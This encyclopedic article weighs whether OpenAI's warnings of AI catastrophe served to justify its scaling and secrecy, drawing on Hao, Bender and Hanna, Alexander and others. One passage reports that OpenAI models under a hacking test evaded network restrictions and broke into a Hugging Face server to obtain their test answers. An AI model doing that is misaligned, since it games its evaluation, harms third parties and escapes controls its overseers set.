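# The claim that warnings of AI catastrophe legitimized OpenAI's scaling and secrecy

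## OpenAI, existential risk and what the claim says

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a small group of engineers and researchers founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its leaders have warned from the beginning that the technology they hope to build could do great harm and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. OpenAI has since become more secretive about its research and has spent billions of dollars on ever larger models. By May 2026 it had a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

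Critics hold that warnings of AI catastrophe helped bring about OpenAI's scaling and secrecy. The best known is the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* appeared in 2025. On this view, talk of a machine that could kill everyone advertised the company, excused its secrecy and made an expensive race look like a duty. Others reply that the founders meant what they said, and that they built large models because large models had worked in experiments. A third group also believes the founders were sincere, but blames the race on their fear. The dispute depends on the meaning of "legitimize", which is to make a course of action seem justified to the people whose consent or support it needs. For OpenAI, those people have included researchers, donors, investors, lawmakers and the public.

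### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for both outcomes in 2002. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Public debate often blurs these distinctions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people use the same phrases for mass death, the collapse of states, extinction and the permanent loss of human control. The best-known warning, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, specifically names extinction: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, records that the heads of the three main companies building advanced AI signed it. Altman was one of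 them.

OpenAI exists to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is economic and does not mention consciousness or danger. OpenAI (2019) described AGI differently when it announced an investment by Microsoft, as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person.

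A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts its weights, a long list of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open models, explains that publishing them lets others reuse, modify or adapt it. Keeping the weights private shuts out both fraudsters and competitors, which is one reason it is hard to infer OpenAI's motives from its secrecy alone.

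Compute is the processing power used to train or run a model. Scaling means improving models mainly by using more compute, more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) rather than by inventing new methods. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, from 2020, was functionally similar but had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes. It could learn new tasks from a few examples. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a discussion among researchers who found it remarkable that scale alone had produced this ability.

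A scaling law puts the relation into a formula. In the basic form given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a model's prediction error, or loss, follows

L(C) = L∞ + a / C^α

where C is compute (or data, or model size), L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, a is a constant, and α measures how fast the rest of the error shrinks. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that such curves held at OpenAI across very wide ranges, in some cases more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent α tends to be small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the error above the floor, and removing half would take about a million times the compute. Progress of this kind is predictable and extremely expensive, so a laboratory that relies on it has to persuade somebody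 to pay.

Misuse risk is harm that people do with a model, as distinct from harm done by a model that escapes human control. When OpenAI (2019) set up a profit-making arm, it listed machines pursuing badly specified goals and malicious people subverting deployed systems as separate concerns, along with an economy that grows without improving human lives. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that introduced GPT-2, warns of misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive content, spam and phishing, which are misuse risks and not existential ones. Anyone who cites GPT-2 as a case of exploiting the fear of extinction therefore has to show how one fear led to the other.

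### From nonprofit to the Musk trial

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman and Musk were co-chairs, the machine learning researcher Ilya Sutskever was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The founders promised to strongly encourage publication and to share any patents with the world. They also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much damage human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". Conn (2015) reproduced the statement the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. In that copy the founders wanted AI spread as broadly "as is possible safely", which shows that they qualified their openness from the first day. The word "safely" is missing from the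 version now on OpenAI's website.

The founders also announced that funders had committed $1 billion. According to an account OpenAI (2024) published after Musk sued, the nonprofit received much less, under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In an email, Musk had urged the founders to announce the $1 billion figure to avoid "sounding hopeless".

In early 2017, according to the same account, the leaders concluded that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of compute a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. They and Musk agreed that they needed a for-profit company but then disagreed about who would control it. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018, according to the timeline in OpenAI (2024). OpenAI published its Charter that April, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it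 on 10 April.

Much of the later argument concerns a few months of 2019. On 14 February OpenAI introduced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, citing concerns about malicious use. On 11 March it created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of GPT-2 while people watched for harm. On 22 July Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling the technology.

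OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 in the paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). GPT-4 followed in March 2023.

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The directors said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and cited no danger from the technology (OpenAI, 2023). Altman was back within days. Hao's book came out on 20 May 2025 (Kirkus Reviews, *Empire of AI*). In April 2026, Altman published new principles for the company, which put less weight on a future AGI than the Charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

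Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit, went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026 (Scripps News). The trial ended on 18 May with a finding that Musk had sued too late, so the jury never ruled on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

### Four claims in one

The critics' case bundles together four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

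One claim is about marketing. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so a warning can also advertise the product to customers, investors and recruits. Wording alone is weak evidence for this. A critic might point out that OpenAI closed its GPT-2 post by inviting people excited about cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs, but the company also closed its announcement of OpenAI LP with a hiring notice. The marketing claim needs evidence that the danger itself attracted attention, money or staff.

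The claim about secrecy has a firmer starting point, because OpenAI made the argument explicitly. In its Charter, it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and it quoted that sentence ten months later when it held back GPT-2. It is unclear how much of the later secrecy those concerns explain, since keeping research unpublished also has commercial value.

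The claim about scaling rests on a longer argument: AGI may be dangerous; whoever builds it will have great influence over how it turns out; a careful group should therefore be among the leaders; and leading takes the biggest computers. OpenAI put the middle steps into the Charter, where it wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. The last step is an engineering claim, which OpenAI made when it created OpenAI LP, explaining that it had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic systems used the most computational power. Fear of catastrophe could justify wanting to be ahead, but it could not show that larger models were the way to get there, and a laboratory without that fear could have drawn the same conclusion from the same experiments.

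The race claim is the broadest, because it concerns other companies as well as OpenAI. In the Charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Critics charge that fear of a race produced one. To establish that, they need evidence of why OpenAI's rivals acted as they did, which no OpenAI document can provide by itself.

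### Motive, function and three questions

People arguing about OpenAI often conflate why its leaders issued warnings with what the warnings accomplished, but an answer to one question does not settle the other. A general who honestly dreads an invasion may get a bigger army by saying so. Similarly, a private email showing that Altman or Sutskever truly feared AGI would not refute the claim that the fear legitimized OpenAI's strategy. Sincere belief may even legitimize a strategy better than pretence, because colleagues and recruits can tell the difference. Showing that a warning brought in money or talent would not establish bad faith either, since true warnings can be useful to the people who give them.

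In the Scientific American interview *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao called it "really hard to figure out" whether Altman believes in AGI's promise and danger or has found such beliefs politically useful. Some critics allege cynicism, and evidence of sincerity counts directly against that charge, but it counts for little against the broader claim about legitimation. That claim depends on the answers to three questions, which apply equally to the marketing, the secrecy, the scaling and the race.

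The claim requires that the safety argument was made at the time, to the people concerned, and about the danger in question. Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI shows why this needs checking. In the public announcement, Brockman argued from benefits (climate change, health care, education) and from the cost of computing power. The announcement mentions safe deployment as one condition of success but does not mention extinction. Whatever the two companies said to each other in private, their public case for the deal was mostly hopeful.

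Headlines are poor evidence that the warnings persuaded anyone whose support mattered, because a frightening story can spread widely among people with no influence over OpenAI, and many who repeat it may be mocking it. Better evidence would be a researcher who joined because of the danger, a donor who gave because of it, or a lawmaker who changed a bill because of it.

The hardest of the three questions is whether events would have differed without the warnings, because ordinary commercial pressures pushed the same way. Fortune (2019) explained the turn to Microsoft without mentioning catastrophe. It reported that OpenAI had to pay market rates for server time, while many rival laboratories belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not, and that Musk, OpenAI's biggest early donor, had cut back. To make progress on the question, one can check whether a decision came before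 the safety argument for it, compare OpenAI with companies that made the same choice without talking about extinction, and read what the founders told each other in private. The answer may still be a matter of degree, since warnings that did not cause a decision may have made it easier to defend, staff or fund.

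## The critics' case that talk of catastrophe served the company

Karen Hao has made the fullest case that OpenAI's warnings helped it defend, staff and fund its work. She began reporting on the company in 2019, for MIT Technology Review. Her book *Empire of AI* draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview with her. Roughly 90 of them were current or former OpenAI executives and employees, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. Hao also had company memos and Slack messages, according to *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review of the book.

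OpenAI refused to speak with her for three years after her first profile of it. When she was working on the book, the company's press office withdrew an invitation to interview staff at headquarters, and Altman would not talk to her. Her sources are good evidence of what people inside OpenAI said and believed, but weaker evidence of why investors or lawmakers went along with it.

### Hao's argument

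Hao compares OpenAI to a colonial empire. Part of the comparison concerns the extraction of resources, such as cheap labour in Kenya or water in drought-stricken Chile, where Google planned a data center. She also applies it to warnings of catastrophe. European empires, she told Hendrix, each claimed to be better than the others and cited its rivals' wickedness as a reason to grow stronger. In her view, AI companies now talk the same way, each presenting itself as the only one fit to bring people to heaven and warning that the others may send everyone to hell. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had talked about AGI before OpenAI existed. But on Hao's account, unlike DeepMind, OpenAI treated AGI as a race and as a goal that required enormous scale.

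In the book, and in an extract that MIT Technology Review published, Hao traces OpenAI's haste, its use of resources and its collection of data to one assumption, the need "to be first or perish". Her inference can be set out in steps:

1. OpenAI's leaders told employees, backers and the public that AGI could bring great benefit or catastrophe, depending on who built it.
2. They presented OpenAI as the builder with the right motives, and its rivals as a danger.
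3. If all that is true, OpenAI has to get there first.
4. OpenAI's leaders believed that getting there first took ever larger models, and therefore more computers, more data and less time for deliberation.
5. People whose work, money or permission OpenAI needed put up with the costs because they found this reasoning convincing.
6. Talk of catastrophe therefore legitimized what OpenAI did.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are empirical claims about what people said and believed, and Hao's interviews and documents are the right kind of evidence for them. Step 3 is reasoning that Hao attributes to OpenAI but does not accept. Her case does not depend on that reasoning being sound, because a bad argument can still persuade people.

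Step 5 is also empirical, and most of the case depends on it. An interview can show that an engineer thought about saving humanity while working late, but it cannot easily show that the engineer would have turned down an interesting, well-paid job at a company with no such mission. Deck adds to this difficulty by observing that consumer technology companies such as Netflix, Amazon and Twitter had chased growth for two decades before ChatGPT. Those companies wanted more users rather than larger models, but they needed no story about extinction to get investors to pay for expansion.

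Hao's reporting from Kenya includes a case of OpenAI using its mission to justify a burden placed on other people. In 2021, workers for an outsourcing firm called Sama read and sorted violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. One of them, Mophat Okinyi, had to review 15,000 items a month and earned less than $13 a day. When Hao wrote about the work for The Wall Street Journal, she recalls, OpenAI answered that it was "necessary to achieve our mission of being beneficial for humanity". That justification appealed to the promised benefits of AI rather than its dangers. Hao tends to treat the promises and the warnings as parts of one story, but a critic who blames the warnings in particular has to separate the two, because the promises alone might have done much to legitimize the company's conduct.

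#### Genuine fear and its uses

Hao does not say that the fear was fake. She told the online magazine Big Think that she had originally taken talk of utopia and doom for rhetoric, something that people in the industry spread to consolidate their power. She changed her mind while reporting, after meeting people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing them and everyone they loved. (The phrase "marketing ploy" appears in Big Think's introduction to the interview and is not Hao's.)

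She thinks the industry's culture turns employees into believers. People at OpenAI whom she had followed for years changed their beliefs dramatically after they joined, because everyone they spoke to each day shared the same fervour. If she is right, an employee's fear can be sincere but still be poor evidence of real danger, since the workplace helped to produce it.

Hao is more critical of the founders. She says Musk and Altman disliked Google's dominance of AI, wanted to dominate it themselves, and "came up with a really good story" about why this was the right thing to do. Her interviews with employees who joined later cannot establish whether this was the founders' motive.

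The rest of Hao's argument does not depend on motive. She calls the optimists "boomers" and the pessimists "doomers", and she thinks both camps spread the idea that AI is inevitable, all-powerful and best left to a tiny group. She tells people who campaign about extinction that they are giving the companies "justification for maintaining really tight control over the technology". This applies even to OpenAI's opponents, some of whom, she says, now admit that they set out to slow AI down and instead sped it up.

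That last charge needs more support than the others, because many warnings came with demands that would have hurt the companies. For instance, the open letter that Musk and others signed in March 2023 called for an immediate moratorium on training more powerful systems. To show that such a letter helped OpenAI, a critic has to explain why readers took in the claim about AI's power but ignored the request for a moratorium.

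### Criti-hype and the charge of salesmanship

Some critics argue more bluntly that the warnings are advertising. They use the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, defined in his essay *You're Doing It Wrong* as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic takes a company's boasts about its product at face value, recasts them as threats, and spreads them to a new audience. For example, an article warning that a social network can control its users' minds also promotes the network to advertisers by implying that its ads work.

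Vinsel's complaint was about critics outside the companies. In a 2024 follow-up, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes, he faulted progressive academics for studying the latest hyped inventions instead of technologies already doing harm. In *The extinction pitch*, the left-wing writer Seymour (2026) applies the idea to the industry's own staff. He asks why anyone would build a machine they think has a 10% chance of killing everybody, and answers, "The risk is the justification." If conscientious people do not build it with constraints, the thinking goes, worse people will build it without them. He adds that such claims have not hurt the companies' market value, and cites internal reports that put Anthropic's worth at $965 billion.

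The headlines over these essays are more accusatory than the essays. Jacobin published Seymour's essay two days earlier as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a title that suggests deliberate selling, but Seymour writes that he does not doubt the good faith of the researchers he discusses. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, comes closer to alleging intent. The full headline of Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) continues "So It Can Fill Its Pockets", and the subheading says that stories of rogue AI generate press and impress investors. The essay's opening is milder. Marx asks readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution because its members may not be the most trustworthy narrators of where the technology is heading. That is sensible advice about interested parties, but it is not evidence of a plan to deceive, such as a memo,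 a pitch to investors or a witness's account of a meeting.

Michael Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He reasons that the companies are raising sums that make sense only if they are selling the most powerful technology ever, and that nothing makes a technology sound more powerful than a warning that it could end human history. He concludes that the warnings are part of the pitch, "intentional or not".

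Serazio's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He observes that the 2023 open letter came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, but so did GPT-4 and the spread of ChatGPT, either of which gave investors a reason to spend. His own research also counts against his argument, since he studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials promote convenience, showing AI organizing book clubs and writing children's fan letters. Perhaps AI companies save the frightening version for investors, who have different reasons to be impressed, but showing this would require evidence from investors.

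Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) offers another version of the argument, treating hype as a structural part of an American economy in which venture capital dominates technology. Venture capitalists bet on companies that might become enormous, so founders who predict enormous consequences, good or bad, have an advantage in raising money. No one has to lie, because investors can simply give more money to people who already hold dramatic beliefs. The explanation is plausible, but it covers every startup with a grand story, so it does little to explain why OpenAI's story included extinction.

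Some critics of the industry think this line of attack is a mistake. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among habits that fall "woefully short" of explaining what is going on. In their view, big technology companies have allied with the far right and AI is causing a jobs crisis. A reader who has learned only that AI is a bluff will be badly prepared for either development.

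#### Whether the danger has to be exaggerated

The advertising argument is much stronger if the danger is unreal, because "hype" implies exaggeration. Seymour argues that the danger is unreal. He says people who fear extinction start by using a model's "goal" to mean only a regularity that researchers observe in its output, which is harmless. They then slide into treating the goal as a real cause that can generate new goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. He calls this a fantasy because, in his view, a language model has no more inner purpose than a thermostat.

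This argument is not decisive, because safety depends on whether a system reliably acts as if it had a goal, including when people try to stop it, and a system can do that without wanting anything. Seymour's own example shows the problem. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face reported an intrusion into its internal datasets, and OpenAI then admitted that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards relaxed. The models inferred that a Hugging Face server held the answers to their test, got around the restrictions on their network access, and broke in. Seymour says that nothing went rogue, because hacking was what the test called for, and he blames OpenAI's sloppiness. That may be right, but the models still got past restrictions that had been put there deliberately.

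Evidence that AI is more dangerous than sceptics thought weakens the charge that the warnings are hype, but not Hao's argument that they legitimized OpenAI's scaling and secrecy. A company can use a real danger as an excuse.

### Present harms and the pursuit of AGI

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna add that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, they describe a forum on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer convened in Washington in late 2023. Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such numbers "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact", and suspect that the numbers appeal to powerful people by letting them imagine themselves as heroes while ignoring threats to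 actual people.

The critics cite specific people harmed by facial recognition. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driver's licence photograph to a frame from a security video. In February 2023, police held Porcha Woodruff for eleven hours when she was eight months pregnant because of another facial recognition match, although the person in the footage was not visibly pregnant. Most of the known false matches involve Black people.

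The spread from 0 to 90% suggests that the people in the room had no agreed way of measuring the risk. It does not show that the risk is small, since experts with no method can underestimate a danger as easily as they can exaggerate it. The scene also does not establish that concern about catastrophe displaced concern about present harms. Civil rights groups were in the room too, and Schumer's summary afterwards mentioned both immediate and long-term risks. Researchers have since tested by experiment whether stories of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms.

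In a passage quoted by Religion News Service, Bender and Hanna write that some people who sign public warnings are genuinely worried, but that for others signing is "a running of the con". They also find it strange that nearly all of those who predict doom think AI development is good on balance, and that many have built careers on it. They see enthusiasts and doomsayers as two sides of the same coin. Scroll.in's review of their book says the two groups share an almost religious faith in the technology, and that this faith dominates the debate and leaves the companies in control. Hao reaches much the same conclusion about boomers and doomers.

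Bender and Hanna also think that AI is far less capable than its makers say, but that view is now out of date. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, says their account of what AI can do would have been accurate in 2020. The wrongful arrests are evidence of harm even if that account is wrong, because people can suffer whether software works badly or well. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, argues that the two complaints are linked, because overstating AI's abilities has encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready.

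In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. They trace the problem to an ideology they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres (2026) writes in *The Media Is Failing Us* that these movements share the hope of using superintelligent machines to create new posthuman species and settle the universe. Torres, who belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, says that its members founded the major AI companies to realize this vision, and that profit became a significant motive only after ChatGPT.

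This account is hard to reconcile with the salesmanship charge. If Torres is right, the founders believed what they said, and the problem is what they believed. The account also changes what "safety" means. In this worldview, an existential catastrophe is anything that prevents the posthuman future, so a machine that its makers consider safe might still lead to the end of the human species. As a former insider, Torres can speak with authority about what people in the movement thought. But a founder's links to a movement do not establish which of its ideas guided a given decision, and the seven movements disagree about a good deal.

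### The Coxon resignation

The argument resumed on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the rival company that former OpenAI staff had founded. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing toward superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts within two days.

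Coxon anticipated the critics, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but he had heard the same people express fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". According to the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he then published a plan to keep building.

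The episode counts against the view that the warnings are a deliberate sales technique. Someone using fear to sell would be expected to sound more frightened in public than in private, and Coxon described the reverse. He also left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). His resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, because an insincere person would not have given up the options. It is weaker evidence about his colleagues, whose private remarks the public knows only through him, and it reveals very little about what OpenAI's founders believed in 2015 or 2019.

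Amodei's reply is more useful than Coxon's resignation to critics who judge warnings by their effects. Amodei, the head of a leading company, accepted most of a warning about human extinction and carried on. Critics can reasonably say that a warning no longer restrains a company that can endorse it without giving anything up. But they cannot conclude that the warning helped Anthropic, because a company might agree with a critic simply to limit the damage.

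The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, was more troubled by the news coverage. He wrote that few journalists had asked where the claims came from, and that the rest apparently assumed the people who make the technology must know best. In his view, the industry had set the terms of the debate so successfully that its leaders now seemed to believe their own myth. Hao had also described how people who invent a story come to believe it.

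Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the leading AI companies, trusts Coxon on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon worked among them. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) says he thinks Coxon is outside his expertise on whether humanity will survive the next five years. Marcus argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, nobody has given a convincing account of how that would lead to it killing everyone.

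Marcus nevertheless argues that a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because every time its proponents say that AI will kill everyone, "VCs toss in billions more". He thinks the fear is mistaken but accepts that it is sincere, a view that Coxon and Hubinger support. But he names no investor who put in money because of a warning, and investors had plenty of other reasons to invest, including products that people were paying for.

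### What each version must prove

The critics often quote one another, but their arguments need different evidence.

| Version | What its holders must prove | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate salesmanship: the headline over Marx's essay, and Bender and Hanna on some signatories | Leaders issued warnings that they did not believe, in order to attract money or attention | Private messages that express as much fear as the public statements, or more |
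| Advertising in effect, whatever the intent: Serazio, Seymour | The danger itself, and not just the product's usefulness, won over particular investors, customers or recruits | Successful pitches to those people that leave the danger out |
| Legitimation: Hao | People whose support OpenAI needed accepted its haste, secrecy or use of resources because of the warnings, and would have resisted more without them | Similar companies that never mentioned extinction and met no more resistance |
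| Displacement: Bender and Hanna | Attention to extinction reduced concern or action about present harms | Concern about both rising together |
| Ideology: Gebru and Torres | Beliefs about a posthuman future shaped what the founders decided to build | Early decisions that commercial or scientific aims explain just as well |

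## Two rival accounts that take the fear as sincere

Hao accepts that many people at OpenAI were truly afraid of what they were building. Two other groups also believe OpenAI's caution was honest, but they draw different conclusions. The company's defenders say its strategy was reasonable, while many of the people who most fear extinction say the strategy made extinction more likely.

### The case that the caution was honest

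Fear of superhuman machines is older than OpenAI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the control problem, the difficulty of ensuring that a machine much smarter than people acts only in ways people would want. Elektor's *OpenAI*, an article about the company's launch, discusses the founders' plan alongside Bostrom's book. A small field was already working on the risks of advanced AI when OpenAI launched. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review for donors, listed two institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each, a few newer organizations, and a $10 million gift from Musk for research grants.

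Altman published his own warning earlier in 2015, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he argued for regulation and guessed that such machines were probably still decades away.

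Altman wrote his essays about this fear seven years before ChatGPT came out, so he cannot have invented it to sell that product. But he co-founded OpenAI in the same year as the essays, and he may already have had a laboratory in mind. The evidence about Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he led Anthropic, is less open to this doubt. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of a conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject. Amodei did not work in the technology industry at the time.

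Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the essay to answer three versions of the cynical story: that the warnings are hype, that they distract from present harms, and that they are meant to produce rules only a few big companies can meet. He calls all three "clearly false". The dates refute the idea that the companies made up the danger once they had something to sell, but they don't affect Hao's argument.

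#### Scientists outside the companies

Alexander's other main evidence is that experts who don't work at AI companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to be a higher priority.

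He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. Both began warning the public about catastrophe in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until May 2023 and left, according to Fortune (2026), so that he could speak freely about the risk. LeCun is the only one of the three who now runs an AI company, and he says he is not worried, which fits poorly with the view that fear of AI comes from having a financial stake in it.

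A few former employees have also made sacrifices to give their warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Economists would call his refusal, like Coxon's resignation, a costly signal of sincerity.

This evidence makes it hard to maintain that companies invented the danger, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's early choices. Hinton and Bengio spoke up after ChatGPT, so their authority could not have guided the founders in 2015 or reassured anyone about GPT-2 in 2019. The survey also has the same weakness as the p(doom) figures at Schumer's forum, because nobody had an agreed method for estimating the risk.

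Some critics of the industry accept that the fear is sincere but dismiss the danger. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, writes that the warnings are not "just marketing hype" and that the people who issue them believe them, but he sees no reason for anyone else to. He notes that practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, a subculture with its own blogs, forums and assumptions. Hao's observation that new employees pick up the fear from their colleagues supports giving less weight to the fears of laboratory staff. It is a weaker reason to discount the fears of the conference researchers, who come from a much wider population.

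Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and says that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligence at all. Recent progress makes that a risky claim. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, remarks that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Still, a machine that can prove theorems cannot necessarily escape control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's founders were always describing a danger from later systems, and current systems still do not pose it.

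#### Whether a lethal product sells

Companies do not usually tell the public that their product may kill everyone. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. He recounts that in December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking, and decided to ask for more research. He argues that tobacco companies spread doubt about a harm that scientists had found, while AI companies flood the debate with warnings about harms that might come later.

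His comparison explains how talk of the future could delay rules about the present, but not why a company would draw attention to a danger that might lead a government to shut it down. The usual answer is regulatory capture, in which a company welcomes rules because they hurt smaller rivals more. The laws a company supports are a test of that answer, because a company seeking protection from competitors should favour licences it can easily obtain and oppose limits on its own largest models.

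The warnings have brought hostility. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled that the public has believed their warnings. Seymour replies that the companies' market value has not suffered, but this shows only that the warnings did not ruin them.

The leaders of the largest technology companies have mostly played down the danger, which is strange if warning of it is good advertising. According to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), industry insiders and political groups have promoted the story that concern about AI safety is a "psyop", perhaps on behalf of big technology companies. This counts against the idea that the warnings serve the industry as a whole. They could still serve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose competitors would then have good reason to attack the warnings.

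The same behaviour can easily fit both stories, as it did in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post about extinction for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A few days later, Altman and Amodei both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI was delaying its own listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A company using fear to sell shares would have little reason to delay the sale, but companies postpone listings for many reasons, so the delay alone does not show OpenAI's motive.

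### "Better us than them"

Sincerely fearing AGI does not by itself justify building it. Defenders of OpenAI's strategy rely on the reasoning in its Charter, that a careful group should be among the leaders because the leaders will shape how AGI turns out. This argument also depends on assuming that somebody will build AGI whatever OpenAI does, and that OpenAI will stay more careful than the likely alternatives.

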